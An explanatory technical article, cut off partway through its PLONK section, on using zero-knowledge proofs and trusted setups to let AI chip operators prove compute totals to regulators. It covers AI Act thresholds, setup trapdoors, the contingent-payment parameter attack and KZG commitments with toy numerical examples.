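# Trusted setup choices for zero-knowledge proofs of compute compliance between adversarial parties

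## Proving a compute total without showing the records

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. People who work on AI governance are interested in the method because laws and treaty proposals now attach obligations to compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train or run an AI model. The chips' owner usually treats its usage records as trade or state secrets, while the enforcer has little reason to trust a bare total. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner could show that the total stayed under the limit without disclosing the records.

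The most compact proof systems require a trusted setup, in which somebody generates public parameters from a secret number before anyone can make or check a proof. Anyone who knows that number can produce proofs of false totals that pass verification. Other proof systems need no secret, but their proofs are larger. Two parties that distrust each other therefore have to agree on which kind of system to use, and on who handles the secret if there is one, before the first report is due.

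### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) listed the threshold as in force in June 2026. The EU amended the Act during 2026. The Act applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

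Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a US federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Both rules relied on developers' self-reported figures, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the US or the UK.

Crossing either threshold only triggers duties. Some treaty proposals would instead cap compute, in some cases by halting a chip once it had used up its allowance.

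### The example

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 AI accelerators. Each has a counter that records how many operations the chip performs in a quarter and signs the reading with a cryptographic key. The operator must prove to a regulator that the 10,000 readings add up to at most T.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for NVIDIA's A100 chip. Ten thousand A100s running at that rate for 90 days would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If T is 10²⁵, an operator with that fleet complies only if the chips averaged less than about 41% of peak. T limits a fleet's total over one quarter, whereas the AI Act counts the operations used to train one model, however long that takes. A fleet total under T therefore shows that the fleet trained no model above T within the quarter, but a training run spread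 over two quarters or two fleets could still exceed T.

The operator is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. Courts, other states and anyone else who acts on the result are relying parties. The public inputs, which both sides see, are the limit T, the reporting period, and a commitment C to the readings. A commitment is a short string computed from the readings and a random number. It hides the readings and binds the operator to them, so the operator cannot substitute other figures if a court later orders disclosure. The readings, their signatures and the random number form the witness, the private values that make the statement true.

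The statement has to take the form of a circuit, a fixed set of equations over a finite field, meaning whole numbers that wrap around at some large prime p. Here the circuit expresses four conditions:

1. The readings and the random number produce the commitment C.
2. Each reading carries a valid signature for this period, each from a different certified counter.
3. Each reading lies between 0 and 2⁷² − 1, a range wide enough for a chip at full speed all quarter.
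4. T minus the sum of the readings lies between 0 and 2⁸⁴ − 1.

The circuit needs the last two conditions because "at most" has no meaning among numbers that wrap around. The usual method is to write T minus the sum in binary. The operator supplies 84 private values b₀ to b₈₃, and the circuit forces each to be 0 or 1 with the equation b(b − 1) = 0. Another equation requires that b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … equal this difference. If the sum exceeded T, the difference would wrap around to a number close to p, which is about 2²⁵⁵ in common systems and too large to write in 84 bits. The third condition stops a reading from wrapping around in the same way and acting as a negative number that lowers the sum. Most of the circuit's equations check the 10,000 signatures, and the addition needs almost none.

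Soundness means that a false statement cannot be proved, except with negligible probability. An operator whose readings total more than T therefore has almost no chance of producing a proof that the regulator will accept. In the systems discussed here, this holds against an operator with realistic computing power, but not against one with unlimited power. Zero knowledge protects the operator by ensuring that the regulator learns nothing about the readings except that they total at most T. Formally, the regulator could have simulated the whole proof on its own, without the readings, and nobody could tell the simulation from the real proof.

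A zero-knowledge proof still reveals whatever the statement itself implies. A regulator who could choose a new limit T for each question could find the exact total in about 84 questions by halving the range each time. The law or treaty should therefore set the limit, rather than leaving it to the regulator's discretion.

### Parameters made from a secret

The compact proof systems combine all the circuit's equations into one claim that two polynomials are equal, then test it at a single point τ that nobody knows. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points. Here d is in the tens of millions and there are about 2²⁵⁵ possible points, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing. To run the test, the operator needs τ, τ², τ³ and so on in an encoded form that allows certain calculations but does not reveal τ. These encoded values are the core of the structured reference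 string (SRS), the public parameters that the operator uses to make proofs and the regulator uses to check them.

The secret τ is a trapdoor. An operator who knew it could choose two unequal polynomials that agree at τ, and so falsely prove a total under T whatever the counters recorded. A malformed SRS can also harm the operator by making its proofs leak information about the readings.

A ceremony builds the SRS so that nobody learns the trapdoor. The first contributor picks a secret share τ₁ and publishes parameters for it. The second picks τ₂ and transforms those parameters into parameters for the product τ₁τ₂, without knowing τ₁. Each later contributor does the same, and every contributor is supposed to destroy its share afterward. Recovering the trapdoor takes every share, so it stays unknown if at least one contributor kept its share secret and destroyed it, which is called the one-honest-contributor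 assumption. If the operator, the regulator and a university each contributed, the operator would need both other shares to forge a total. The assumption depends on what contributors did in private, and no later test of the parameters can confirm that a share was destroyed.

### Honest counters and missing chips

A sound proof over false readings is a proof of a false total. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026)

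A review of hardware for such proofs states that the guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions and requires no trust in a chip vendor. This is true of calculating the total from the readings, but the readings themselves still come from the vendor's chips, in a building that the operator controls.

According to Kimpson and colleagues, such counters would need tamper-resistant readouts and trustworthy monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet. NVIDIA's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but Ansari rates these as the weakest option against an adversary, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough.

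A power meter outside the chips offers a partial cross-check. Kimpson and colleagues derived the largest amount of hidden computation that a power trace cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. On A100s, the worst case was 1.16. The fraction can exceed 1 because hidden work may run in a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule built to imitate the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 of declared capacity. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which also let the regulator re-run the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. For the fleet of 10,000 A100s, a bound of 0.059 still allows about 1.4 × 10²⁴ unseen operations a quarter, a seventh of a limit of 10²⁵.

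The proof also does not show that the operator counted every chip. An operator with 12,000 accelerators can submit readings from only 10,000 of them and still meet all four conditions. The remedies lie outside cryptography. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) ranks chip tracking, whistleblowing programmes, limits on unregistered hardware and ordinary intelligence work among the most effective measures against evasion, and describes monitoring internet traffic as unlikely to help much. The proof prevents only one kind of lie, a false total computed from true readings, so the choice of setup matters only where other measures give reason to trust that the readings are accurate and complete.

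### Two parties who know each other

Trusted setups have mostly been used for blockchains, and much of the advice about ceremonies comes from that setting. On a blockchain, anyone may submit a proof, thousands of computers check it, and most users never meet the people who made the parameters. Compute reporting involves a few operators and a few regulators, who know one another and each have a motive to cheat the other. The operator may want to hide work above the limit, while the regulator may want to learn what the readings would reveal, such as when a large training run began or how much of the fleet sits idle.

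A forged compute total can also be harder to detect than a false proof on a blockchain. The false proof usually releases money, so an account may eventually come up short, although currencies that hide their balances weaken this safeguard. The forged total goes into a file and leaves no account short, so it may never be discovered.

How much the parties distrust each other depends on who they are. A national regulator has the legal power to demand documents from a company, send inspectors, hear whistleblowers and impose fines. The company can go to court if the regulator misuses what it learns. A flaw in the proof system would be serious, but the regulator would still have these other ways to find out the truth. Ansari accordingly suggests adapted versions of existing counters for domestic rules with cooperative providers, and separate tamper-proof processors for international verification.

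Two rival states have no court with authority over both. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) makes worst-case assumptions about both sides. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. The prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the agreement in secret. The verifier is a government colluding with its own companies to steal model weights, code and training data. Cankaya's main reassurance is that both want to stay covert, so a cheater holds back when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. The proof would not deter a state that had the trapdoor, because that state's forged proofs would pass every check.

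### Proposals in 2026

Adding up signed readings is a modest task for a proof system, but proving that a training run happened as described is far harder. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is because training takes a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. Two proposals from 2026 address this problem.

Peigné and colleagues sketch a system in which a developer commits to its model design, starting weights and dataset before training begins. During the run, the developer publishes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of intermediate results. The auditor picks steps at random, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that each one followed the committed design. To enforce a compute limit, each step's proof takes the running total from the previous step, adds the number of operations the committed design implies for the current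 step, and checks that the new total is within a bound the developer published at the start. This requires one extra addition and one extra comparison per step. The method doesn't use an on-chip counter, which removes one weakness of the 10,000-accelerator example.

Without the counter, the scheme needs other assumptions. An auditor's device, or a network card with signed firmware, must record the traffic between machines, since otherwise a developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. The device cannot record traffic inside a machine, and the paper leaves open what happens if the device colludes with the developer. The auditor must also keep the random seed for its samples secret until the developer can no longer change its record. A developer who learned the seed earlier could confine its cheating to steps that the auditor would not check.

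Sampling can miss small falsifications. With 1,000 sampled steps, a developer who falsified 1% of a run would escape detection with a probability of about 4 in 100,000, but one who falsified a single step out of 100,000 would escape 99% of the time. This matters less for compute totals, because large understatements can be detected in other ways. For example, extra training steps produce extra network traffic, and a developer who used ten times the declared data would fail at least one of two random checks with 99% probability.

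The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and would add a single-digit percentage of overhead to training. That looks optimistic, because the paper also lists thirteen open problems and acknowledges that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. The backward pass is the half of each training step that computes how to change the weights, and a fundamental obstacle to proving it would force a redesign.

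Cankaya gives zero-knowledge proofs a smaller role. In this design, network taps hash the traffic of the monitored machines, and the verifier receives only the hashes. When the verifier challenges a random sample, the prover feeds the underlying data into an isolated set of computers inside the prover's own facility. At least three systems from different supply chains, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the computation and compare answers before any result leaves the room. This "tentative plan A" depends on guards, inspections and optical parts simple enough for both sides to examine, and each party has to trust its own computer but not the other's. Zero-knowledge proofs are plan B, for when they mature. They would remove the need for the isolated room, and the verifier's devices would never handle the prover's data. The obstacle is the computation they require. Cankaya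 cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and puts the useful number of checks at hundreds to thousands per audit period.

Cankaya also doubts that totals are worth verifying on their own, because the number of training operations is little evidence of whether a state ran an unapproved model or put an approved one to a forbidden use. That objection is strong for a broad treaty but weaker for rules like the AI Act's, where the threshold is itself a total.

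Neither proposal eliminates the question of setup. Peigné and colleagues describe STARK proofs, which need no secret parameters. But they also allow for an outer proof in Groth16, a much more compact system that would bring back an SRS and its trapdoor.

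## What a dishonest setup can do to each side

If the operator has the SRS's trapdoor, the proofs lose soundness, the property that protects the regulator. The operator is also at risk, because a malformed SRS can destroy the zero-knowledge property that protects it.

If the regulator makes the SRS, it can believe the proofs it receives because it knows it has not given the operator the trapdoor, but it may also be able to use the SRS to learn the operator's secrets. A Bitcoin payment protocol let one party make the parameters for the same reason, and in 2017 researchers showed that this party could use them to read the other party's secret. Whether this approach can be fixed depends on which guarantees still hold when the parameters are malicious.

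### Why a trapdoor exists

The formal definition of zero knowledge relies on a simulator, a hypothetical algorithm that produces convincing proofs without the witness. If the operator could run the simulator under real conditions, it could produce a convincing proof without compliant readings. The simulator must therefore have some power that a real prover lacks.

In an interactive proof, the regulator sends random questions and the operator answers them. The simulator needs no trapdoor because it writes both halves of the conversation, so it can choose questions to fit answers it has already prepared. A real operator cannot predict what the regulator will ask. The drawback is that the transcript convinces only the regulator who asked the questions, because a court or another state would know that the regulator could have invented it.

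In a non-interactive proof, the operator sends a single message that any relying party can check later, so there are no questions for the simulator to choose. Ødegaard (2022) explains in *Assumptions, Efficiency and Trust in Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that such proofs require shared parameters unless the security analysis idealises a hash function. These parameters are called a common reference string (CRS), and an SRS is a CRS with algebraic structure. The simulator's power comes from generating the parameters itself, which lets it pick the secret, keep it, and use it to produce proofs.

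The definition also requires that nobody can tell the simulator's parameters from honest ones. The parameters must therefore be "subvertible by design", as Fuchsbauer (2018) puts it in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* (SNARKs are the compact proof systems in practical use). Anyone who generates an SRS and keeps its secret trapdoor can, like the simulator, produce proofs without a witness. This works even when no witness exists, so the trapdoor that establishes zero knowledge also lets its holder prove false totals.

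### Which guarantees survive

Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016), in *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, asked how much security remains when an adversary makes the parameters. They were motivated by Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and promoted, and that became a US and international standard. Its parameters included two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, and anyone who knew the number s for which P = sQ could predict the generator's output. The NSA said only that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". In 2014 researchers demonstrated that the backdoor could break TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. This precedent matters for a compute treaty because either side may be a state with the same abilities and motives.

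Bellare and colleagues defined stronger versions of the usual properties. Subversion soundness means that even a party that made the parameters however it liked, and kept its secrets, cannot prove a false statement. Subversion zero knowledge means that for every such party, a simulator without the witness can reproduce everything the party sees, including its own random choices. They also considered a weaker form of secrecy, witness indistinguishability, under which an observer cannot tell which of two valid witnesses the prover used. Witness indistinguishability gives no protection if a statement has only one witness, because the proof could then disclose it.

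| With honest parameters | Still guaranteed with malicious parameters | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | Soundness | No, except for statements that anyone can check without a proof |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Zero knowledge | Yes, under a strong "knowledge" assumption |
| Soundness and witness indistinguishability | Both | Yes, under a standard assumption |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Witness indistinguishability | Yes, if any system with soundness and zero knowledge exists |

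The impossibility in the top row follows from the simulator. Suppose a system had both zero knowledge and subversion soundness. Anyone could then test a statement as follows:

1. Run the simulator to obtain parameters and their trapdoor.
2. Use the trapdoor to simulate a proof of the statement.
3. Run the verifier on that proof, and call the statement true if the verifier accepts.

If the statement is true, the verifier accepts the simulated proof, because it accepts honest proofs and zero knowledge makes the two indistinguishable. If the statement is false, the verifier rejects, because accepting would mean that someone had made parameters and then proved a false statement under them, which subversion soundness rules out. The procedure therefore distinguishes true statements from false ones without a prover, so a system can have both zero knowledge and subversion soundness only for statements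 that can be checked without a proof.

Proofs for the fleet of 10,000 accelerators need knowledge soundness, a slightly stronger property than soundness. It assures the regulator that the operator actually has a witness, whereas soundness only guarantees that one exists. Here a witness almost always exists. The commitment C is much shorter than the readings, so many other sets of readings would fit it, and valid signatures on those readings exist as numbers even though no counter ever produced them. A trapdoor defeats knowledge soundness too, since it lets somebody without a witness produce proofs. Fuchsbauer knew of no system that combined knowledge soundness under malicious parameters with even witness indistinguishability.

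In the second row of the table, which is the useful one for compute reporting, the operator keeps full secrecy whoever made the parameters, but the regulator's protection depends on the setup. Bellare and colleagues achieved this with a proof that either the statement is true or the prover knows a secret behind the parameters. A simulator can satisfy the second half if it can obtain the secret from whoever made the parameters. The knowledge assumption makes this possible, since it states that nobody can output numbers with a certain structure without knowing the secret that relates them.

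### How a hash function avoids the problem

The impossibility result applies when an adversary can choose everything the two sides share. Systems in the random oracle model avoid this by sharing a public hash function, which the security analysis treats as if its outputs were truly random. In that analysis, the simulator may set some of the outputs to suit its proof. A real operator cannot do this, because a fixed function such as SHA-256 gives everyone the same output for the same input. The simulator's advantage therefore does not depend on a secret that someone could keep or steal. Bulletproofs and STARKs take this approach, replacing the regulator's random questions with hash outputs (the Fiat–Shamir method). However, real hash functions are not random, so Fuchsbauer describes a proof in this model as a security heuristic for the deployed system.

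Hashing can also produce parameters. In the survey *SoK*, Wang, Cohney and Bonneau (2025) give the example of two group elements, one obtained by hashing a public constant followed by 0 and the other by hashing the same constant followed by 1. Nobody can compute the number that relates the two elements. Anyone can repeat this derivation, unlike the NSA's, which was classified.

Hashing cannot generate an SRS. It contains sequences such as P, τP, τ²P, where P is a point on an elliptic curve and τP means P added to itself τ times. Hashing can yield two unrelated points to serve as P and τP, but not the matching τ²P. According to Fuchsbauer, no known method produces such a triple without somebody knowing τ.

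### The attack on contingent payments

In 2011 the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed zero-knowledge contingent payments, which let strangers trade digital goods for bitcoin. Maxwell and Sean Bowe demonstrated the idea in 2016 with the sale of a Sudoku solution. The seller encrypts the solution under a key and sends the buyer the ciphertext, a hash of the key, and a zero-knowledge proof that the hashed key decrypts the ciphertext to a correct solution. The buyer then posts a payment that the seller can claim only by publishing the key.

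The proof in a zero-knowledge contingent payment required a structured reference string (SRS). Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) quotes Maxwell as calling this "no real limitation since the buyer can perform it". Letting the buyer generate the SRS protected the buyer, who like the regulator fears a false proof, but not the seller, who like the operator fears giving away the solution.

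In *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues (2017) built a malicious buyer. For each cell of the puzzle, the circuit had one private value for every possible digit, equal to 1 if the cell held that digit and 0 otherwise. The SRS contained several elements for each private value, and the seller's software built the proof by multiplying the elements by the values and adding the results. The buyer set almost all of these elements to zero, leaving only those for a single value. One component of the proof was then zero if that value was 0, and a point the buyer could recognise if it was 1.

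Two simpler attempts had failed. Substituting a different circuit did not work because the seller's software derived the circuit's polynomials itself. Choosing a special value of τ leaked the right information, but the software checked each proof before sending it, and these proofs failed. The successful version also set other elements to zero so that every verification equation held. Against the seller's unmodified code, it let the buyer test one guess about one cell before paying, with a one-in-nine chance of finding the digit.

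A regulator could use the same technique on the fleet. The operator's circuit contains the gap between the total and T, written as 84 bits. With T at 10²⁵, the bit b₈₂ shows whether the total was below about 5.2 × 10²⁴, unless the fleet was almost idle. A regulator that built the SRS around that bit would learn from every quarterly proof whether the operator had used more than about half its allowance.

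Electric Coin Company's *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited*, written by the demonstration's developer, accepted that the code had assumed a correctly structured SRS and never tested for zeros. It recommended rejecting malformed parameters and, as an extra precaution, verifying each proof after making it. Verifying the proofs would not have stopped this attack, which the researchers had designed to pass the seller's own verification.

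They also proposed a repair that needed little computation, in which the seller tests only that certain elements are not zero. Fuchsbauer (2019), in *WI is Not Enough*, broke it by changing a single element of the SRS so that a proof was valid only if a chosen private value was 0. The buyer could then tell whether the value was 0 from whether the proof verified. An operator could not protect itself by testing its own proofs first, because withholding a failed proof would reveal the same bit. Fuchsbauer concluded that the prover has to check the consistency of every element.

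### What the full check tests

Fuchsbauer had already specified such a check for Groth16 and several related systems. It relies on a pairing, an operation on elliptic-curve points that can test whether one hidden number is the product of two others. If the hidden numbers in an SRS were 5, 25 and 125, a pairing could confirm that 25 is 5 × 5 and that 125 is 25 × 5 without revealing any of them. In symbols, with e for the pairing and P₁ and P₂ for base points in the two groups it combines, each power of τ must satisfy

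e(τⁱP₁, P₂) = e(τⁱ⁻¹P₁, τP₂).

For Groth16, the operator carries out these tests:

1. The base points and the secret multipliers behind the SRS are not zero, and neither is a polynomial Z, derived from the circuit, at the point τ.
2. Every power of τ follows from the one before it, in both groups.
3. Every element that depends on the circuit matches the value implied by the agreed equations. This exposes an SRS made for a different statement.
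4. The elements that the regulator uses for verification come from the same secrets as those that the operator uses for proving.

An SRS that passes has exactly the form an honest generator would have produced from some choice of secrets, but its maker may have chosen those secrets non-randomly and may still know them. The operator's secrecy still holds because the operator adds two fresh random numbers to each Groth16 proof. In a well-formed SRS, these make two of the proof's three elements uniformly random, and the verification equation then determines the third. Proofs made from different valid witnesses therefore have exactly the same distribution, so nobody can tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

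This result requires no unproven assumption, and it is enough to hide the fleet's readings if the parties use a commitment scheme in which any set of readings could have produced C. For full subversion zero knowledge, Fuchsbauer needed a knowledge assumption, namely that anyone who outputs P, τP and τ²P, with matching elements in the second group, knows τ. A proof in an idealised model, where attackers use only a group's basic operations, supports this assumption. Campanelli and colleagues note that this form of zero knowledge is somewhat weak because it does not cover every kind of prior information a verifier might hold. A regulator with inspection reports has plenty of prior information, which is a reason to choose a commitment scheme for which the assumption-free result is enough.

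The check needs no change to Groth16. Pinocchio, the older system that the Sudoku software used, needs four extra elements in its SRS.

### What it costs

Campanelli and colleagues estimated that checking the parameters for the Sudoku circuit, which had about 115,000 constraints (equations), would take just over an hour. Pinocchio needs at least seven pairing checks per constraint, and each took 4.5 milliseconds on their test machine. Making a proof, by comparison, took 5.5 seconds. The check was therefore too slow for a small purchase in which every buyer supplies new parameters.

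Compute reporting is a better fit, because the operator has to check each SRS only once and can then use it every quarter. At the same rate, a circuit with 20 million constraints would take about a week to check on one machine. The check could be faster than that, because Groth16 has fewer elements per constraint, the tests can run in parallel, and batching can combine thousands of pairing equations into one. The expense of checking is trivial for a company with 10,000 accelerators.

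The protection holds only if the operator runs the check with software it trusts, on the exact parameters it will use. The operator also needs good random numbers, since a backdoored generator like Dual EC could expose the witness even under a perfect SRS. The choice of elliptic curve could also be subverted. Bellare and colleagues answer that a public, deterministic procedure can generate the group, so each side can repeat it.

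### What the regulator cannot check

The regulator should run the same tests, because some malformed parameters make verification equations accept anything. But no test can show whether the operator knows τ, because the SRS is the same string whether the operator kept τ or deleted it. Wang and colleagues note that a proof of correct form rules out some attacks by the maker, but does not show that the maker deleted the trapdoor. The maker generally can't prove this either, since it could have copied the trapdoor first. Later filings would not expose the fraud, because proofs made with the trapdoor have the same distribution as honest ones.

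A corrupt setup therefore affects the two sides unequally. Fuchsbauer argued informally that Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses SNARKs to hide payments, would keep its users anonymous even if every contributor to its setup ceremony had been malicious, provided users verified the parameters. Those same contributors could have counterfeited unlimited amounts of the currency.

Maxwell's arrangement becomes workable once the full check is added. The regulator makes the SRS alone, the operator checks it once, and each is protected against the other. The arrangement suits cases where only the regulator needs to be convinced and the regulator can protect τ from theft. Others who rely on the proofs get much less from it, because a regulator that holds τ could forge a compliant total for a company it wanted to protect, or for its own state's fleet.

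A ceremony reduces this problem for every party that contributes a share. A court or state that took no part still has to trust that the contributors destroyed their shares, so it matters which institutions contribute.

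## Universal KZG setups

Some proof systems use an SRS that encodes one particular circuit, so a change to a reporting rule would require a new ceremony. Two governments that have finally agreed on who takes part in a ceremony will not want to reopen that negotiation each time. In *Marlin* (2020), Chiesa, Hu and colleagues call the need for another ceremony after every change "unsustainable for many applications".

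A universal setup's SRS consists only of encoded powers of the secret τ. It contains no information about any circuit, so one ceremony serves every circuit up to a fixed size. The best-known universal systems use KZG, a polynomial commitment scheme that Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010 in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*.

### The powers-of-tau string

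The SRS is a list of points on an elliptic curve, usually known as a powers-of-tau string:

P₁, τP₁, τ²P₁, …, τᵈP₁

It also includes P₂ and τP₂ from the second group that the pairing combines with the first. Anyone who has these points can evaluate a polynomial of degree up to d at τ in encoded form, by multiplying each point by a coefficient and adding the results. For f(X) = X² + 3X + 5, the calculation is

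f(τ)P₁ = τ²P₁ + 3(τP₁) + 5P₁.

For example, suppose that numbers wrap around at 101 instead of at a 255-bit prime, that τ is 7, and that we write each point as its hidden multiplier. The string then begins 1, 7, 49, and the encoded value of f(τ) is 49 + 21 + 5 = 75. In a real system, everyone would see the points, but nobody could work out the multipliers from them.

### Committing and opening

The point f(τ)P₁ is the KZG commitment to f. Kate and colleagues wanted short commitments for tasks such as secret sharing, where a dealer reveals values of a polynomial to different people without revealing the polynomial. With earlier methods, the dealer either published one group element per coefficient or hashed the polynomial and later had to disclose all of it. A KZG commitment and the proof of any value are each one point, however many coefficients f has.

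Proving a value is called opening the commitment. It relies on a fact from school algebra: f(X) − v divides exactly by X − z if and only if f(z) = v. An opening takes five steps:

1. The operator publishes the commitment F = f(τ)P₁.
2. The regulator chooses a number z. In a non-interactive proof, a hash function chooses it.
3. The operator sends the value v = f(z) and divides f(X) − v by X − z, which gives a quotient polynomial q(X).
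4. The operator uses the string to compute W = q(τ)P₁ and sends it as the opening proof.
5. The regulator checks that e(F − vP₁, P₂) = e(W, τP₂ − zP₂).

The pairing multiplies hidden numbers, so the last step checks the division at the single point τ by testing whether f(τ) − v equals q(τ)(τ − z).

In the small example, let z be 2. The true value is f(2) = 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. Subtracting 15 from f(X) gives X² + 3X − 10, which factors into (X − 2)(X + 5), so the quotient is X + 5 and the opening proof is 7 + 5 = 12. The regulator accepts because 12 × (7 − 2) and 75 − 15 both equal 60.

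An operator who wanted to claim that f(2) = 1 would have no quotient polynomial to evaluate, because dividing f(X) − 1 by X − 2 leaves a remainder of 14.

### Forging an opening with the trapdoor

Someone who knows τ can skip the division and solve the regulator's check directly for the forged proof W, which has to satisfy 5W = 75 − 1 = 74, modulo 101. Dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 81, because 5 × 81 = 405, which is one more than four times 101. The product 74 × 81 leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 101, so the forged proof is W = 35.

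| | Honest opening | Forged opening |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 75 | 75 |
| Claimed value at 2 | 15 | 1 |
| Opening proof | 12 | 35 |
| Commitment minus claimed value | 60 | 74 |
| Proof × (τ − 2) | 60 | 175, which wraps to 74 |
| Result | Accepted | Accepted |

If these values were compute totals in units of 10²⁴ operations, the operator's true total of 15 would exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations, while the reported total of 1 would be well below it. The regulator sees the same commitment in both cases, and the check passes exactly.

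A cheater without τ cannot do this. The forged proof equals the honest one plus 14 ÷ (τ − 2), so the cheater would need the point (1/(τ − 2))P₁, and the string contains only whole powers of τ. Under the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, no efficient algorithm can produce such a point from the string. Conversely, anyone who opened one commitment to two different values could subtract one proof from the other, divide by the difference between the values, and obtain that point. Kate and colleagues used this argument to prove that KZG openings are binding as long as the assumption holds.

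### Adding a contribution

*Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* explains that a newcomer to the ceremony picks a random number Δ and multiplies the point for the i-th power of τ by Δⁱ. This produces a string for the new secret τΔ, and the newcomer doesn't need to know τ. With Δ = 3, the string 1, 7, 49 becomes 1, 21, 37, because 49 × 9 = 441, which leaves a remainder of 37. The new secret is 21, and its square also leaves a remainder of 37.

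This works because every entry contains only one power of τ. If an entry mixed powers, such as (τ² + τ)P₁, the newcomer would have to multiply the τ² part by Δ² and the τ part by Δ, but could not separate the two parts.

According to Wang and colleagues, each contributor must prove three things: that it knows its own secret, that the new string still has the right structure, and that its secret is not zero. To connect the two strings, the newcomer publishes ΔP₂, and anyone can then check that

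e(τΔP₁, P₂) = e(τP₁, ΔP₂).

Without this link, the newcomer could replace the old string with one made from its own secret, erasing everyone else's contribution. A secret of zero would also erase them, by turning every power after the first entry into zero. Pairing tests on consecutive powers confirm the string's structure, and the operator already needs these tests to protect its own secrecy.

One destroyed secret suffices even if all the earlier contributors colluded. Suppose they know that τ was 7, and the newcomer drew Δ at random from 1 to 100 and destroyed it. The new secret is 7Δ modulo 101, so it could be 21, if Δ was 3, or 22, if Δ was 32. Each of the 100 nonzero values corresponds to exactly one Δ, so knowing the 7 does not narrow the possibilities. The published string does determine the new secret, but extracting it would require solving the discrete logarithm problem that elliptic-curve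 cryptography relies on. The order of contributions doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

The colluders' old forgery method also fails. Under the new string, the commitment to f is 37 + 63 + 5 = 105, or 4 after wrapping. To open it to 1 using their old secret, they would divide 4 − 1 = 3 by 5 and get 41. The regulator multiplies 41 by 21 − 2 = 19, gets 72 instead of 3, and rejects the proof.

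A remaining weakness is that the last contributor sees the string before choosing Δ, and could try many values until the result had some property it liked. Wang and colleagues describe two remedies. Early protocols made contributors commit to their secrets in advance, so organisers had to fix the list of participants and keep them all online. A later protocol finished by mixing in a value from a public source of randomness. *Snarky Ceremonies* (2021) rejects the second remedy because the usual sources are blockchains, whose miners can influence the value. It omits the random value and relies on a proof that the slight bias is not enough to break the proof system. That suits rival states, which would otherwise have to agree on a source of randomness that neither could influence.

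### A regulator that joins years later

In 2018 Groth and colleagues introduced a proof system whose setup parameters can be updated at any time. *Introducing Sonic*, a Bentham's Gaze post about a successor system, explains that someone who distrusts the existing parameters can update them and rely on them from then on.

A state that joins a compute treaty in its fifth year was not at the original ceremony and may suspect that everyone who was there colluded. It can check the current string, multiply in its own secret, destroy that secret, and from then on accept only proofs made with the new string. It does not have to investigate the earlier contributors, because even together they do not know the new trapdoor. The existing members lose no security, because their secrets remain factors in the trapdoor.

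The new contribution does not protect against proofs made before it, so a filing from year three is still only as trustworthy as the people who had contributed by then. The newcomer could ask the operator to prove the old total again under the new string. This is meaningful because the commitment C binds the operator to the readings it held at the time. C must not be a KZG commitment under the old string, because anyone holding the old trapdoor could open C to other readings. A commitment whose base points come from hashing a public constant avoids this weakness. The treaty should require the operator to keep the readings and the random number behind C, since it needs both to make the new proof.

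After each update, all operators have to download the new string, check it, and derive new keys from it, so a treaty would probably schedule updates, perhaps whenever a member joins, instead of allowing them at any moment. A regulator also needs to know that its own share is still in the product after someone else's update. It can store the point τP₁ as it stood right after its contribution and check every later link in the chain, which requires a complete public record of the updates. Wang and colleagues found that many past projects failed to keep their intermediate values, and in some cases even the final string, so no one can assess or extend those setups now.

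### Keys for any circuit from one string

Groth and colleagues' parameters were impractically large, on the order of terabytes according to Bentham's Gaze. In 2019, Sonic cut them to megabytes, small enough to update and verify on a laptop. PLONK and Marlin then made proving much faster. Both use a public calculation to turn a circuit into a short verification key.

PLONK, which Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name, treats a circuit as a list of n gates. Each gate has a left input a, a right input b and an output c, and must satisfy

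q_L·a + q_R·b + q_O·c + q_M·a·b + q_C = 0.

The five q values, called selectors, determine what the gate does. Setting q_M to 1, q_O to −1 and the rest to 0 gives a·b = c, a multiplication. To test that a value b is a bit, the fleet circuit checks b(b − 1) = 0 by setting q_M to 1 and q_L to −1 and using b for both inputs.

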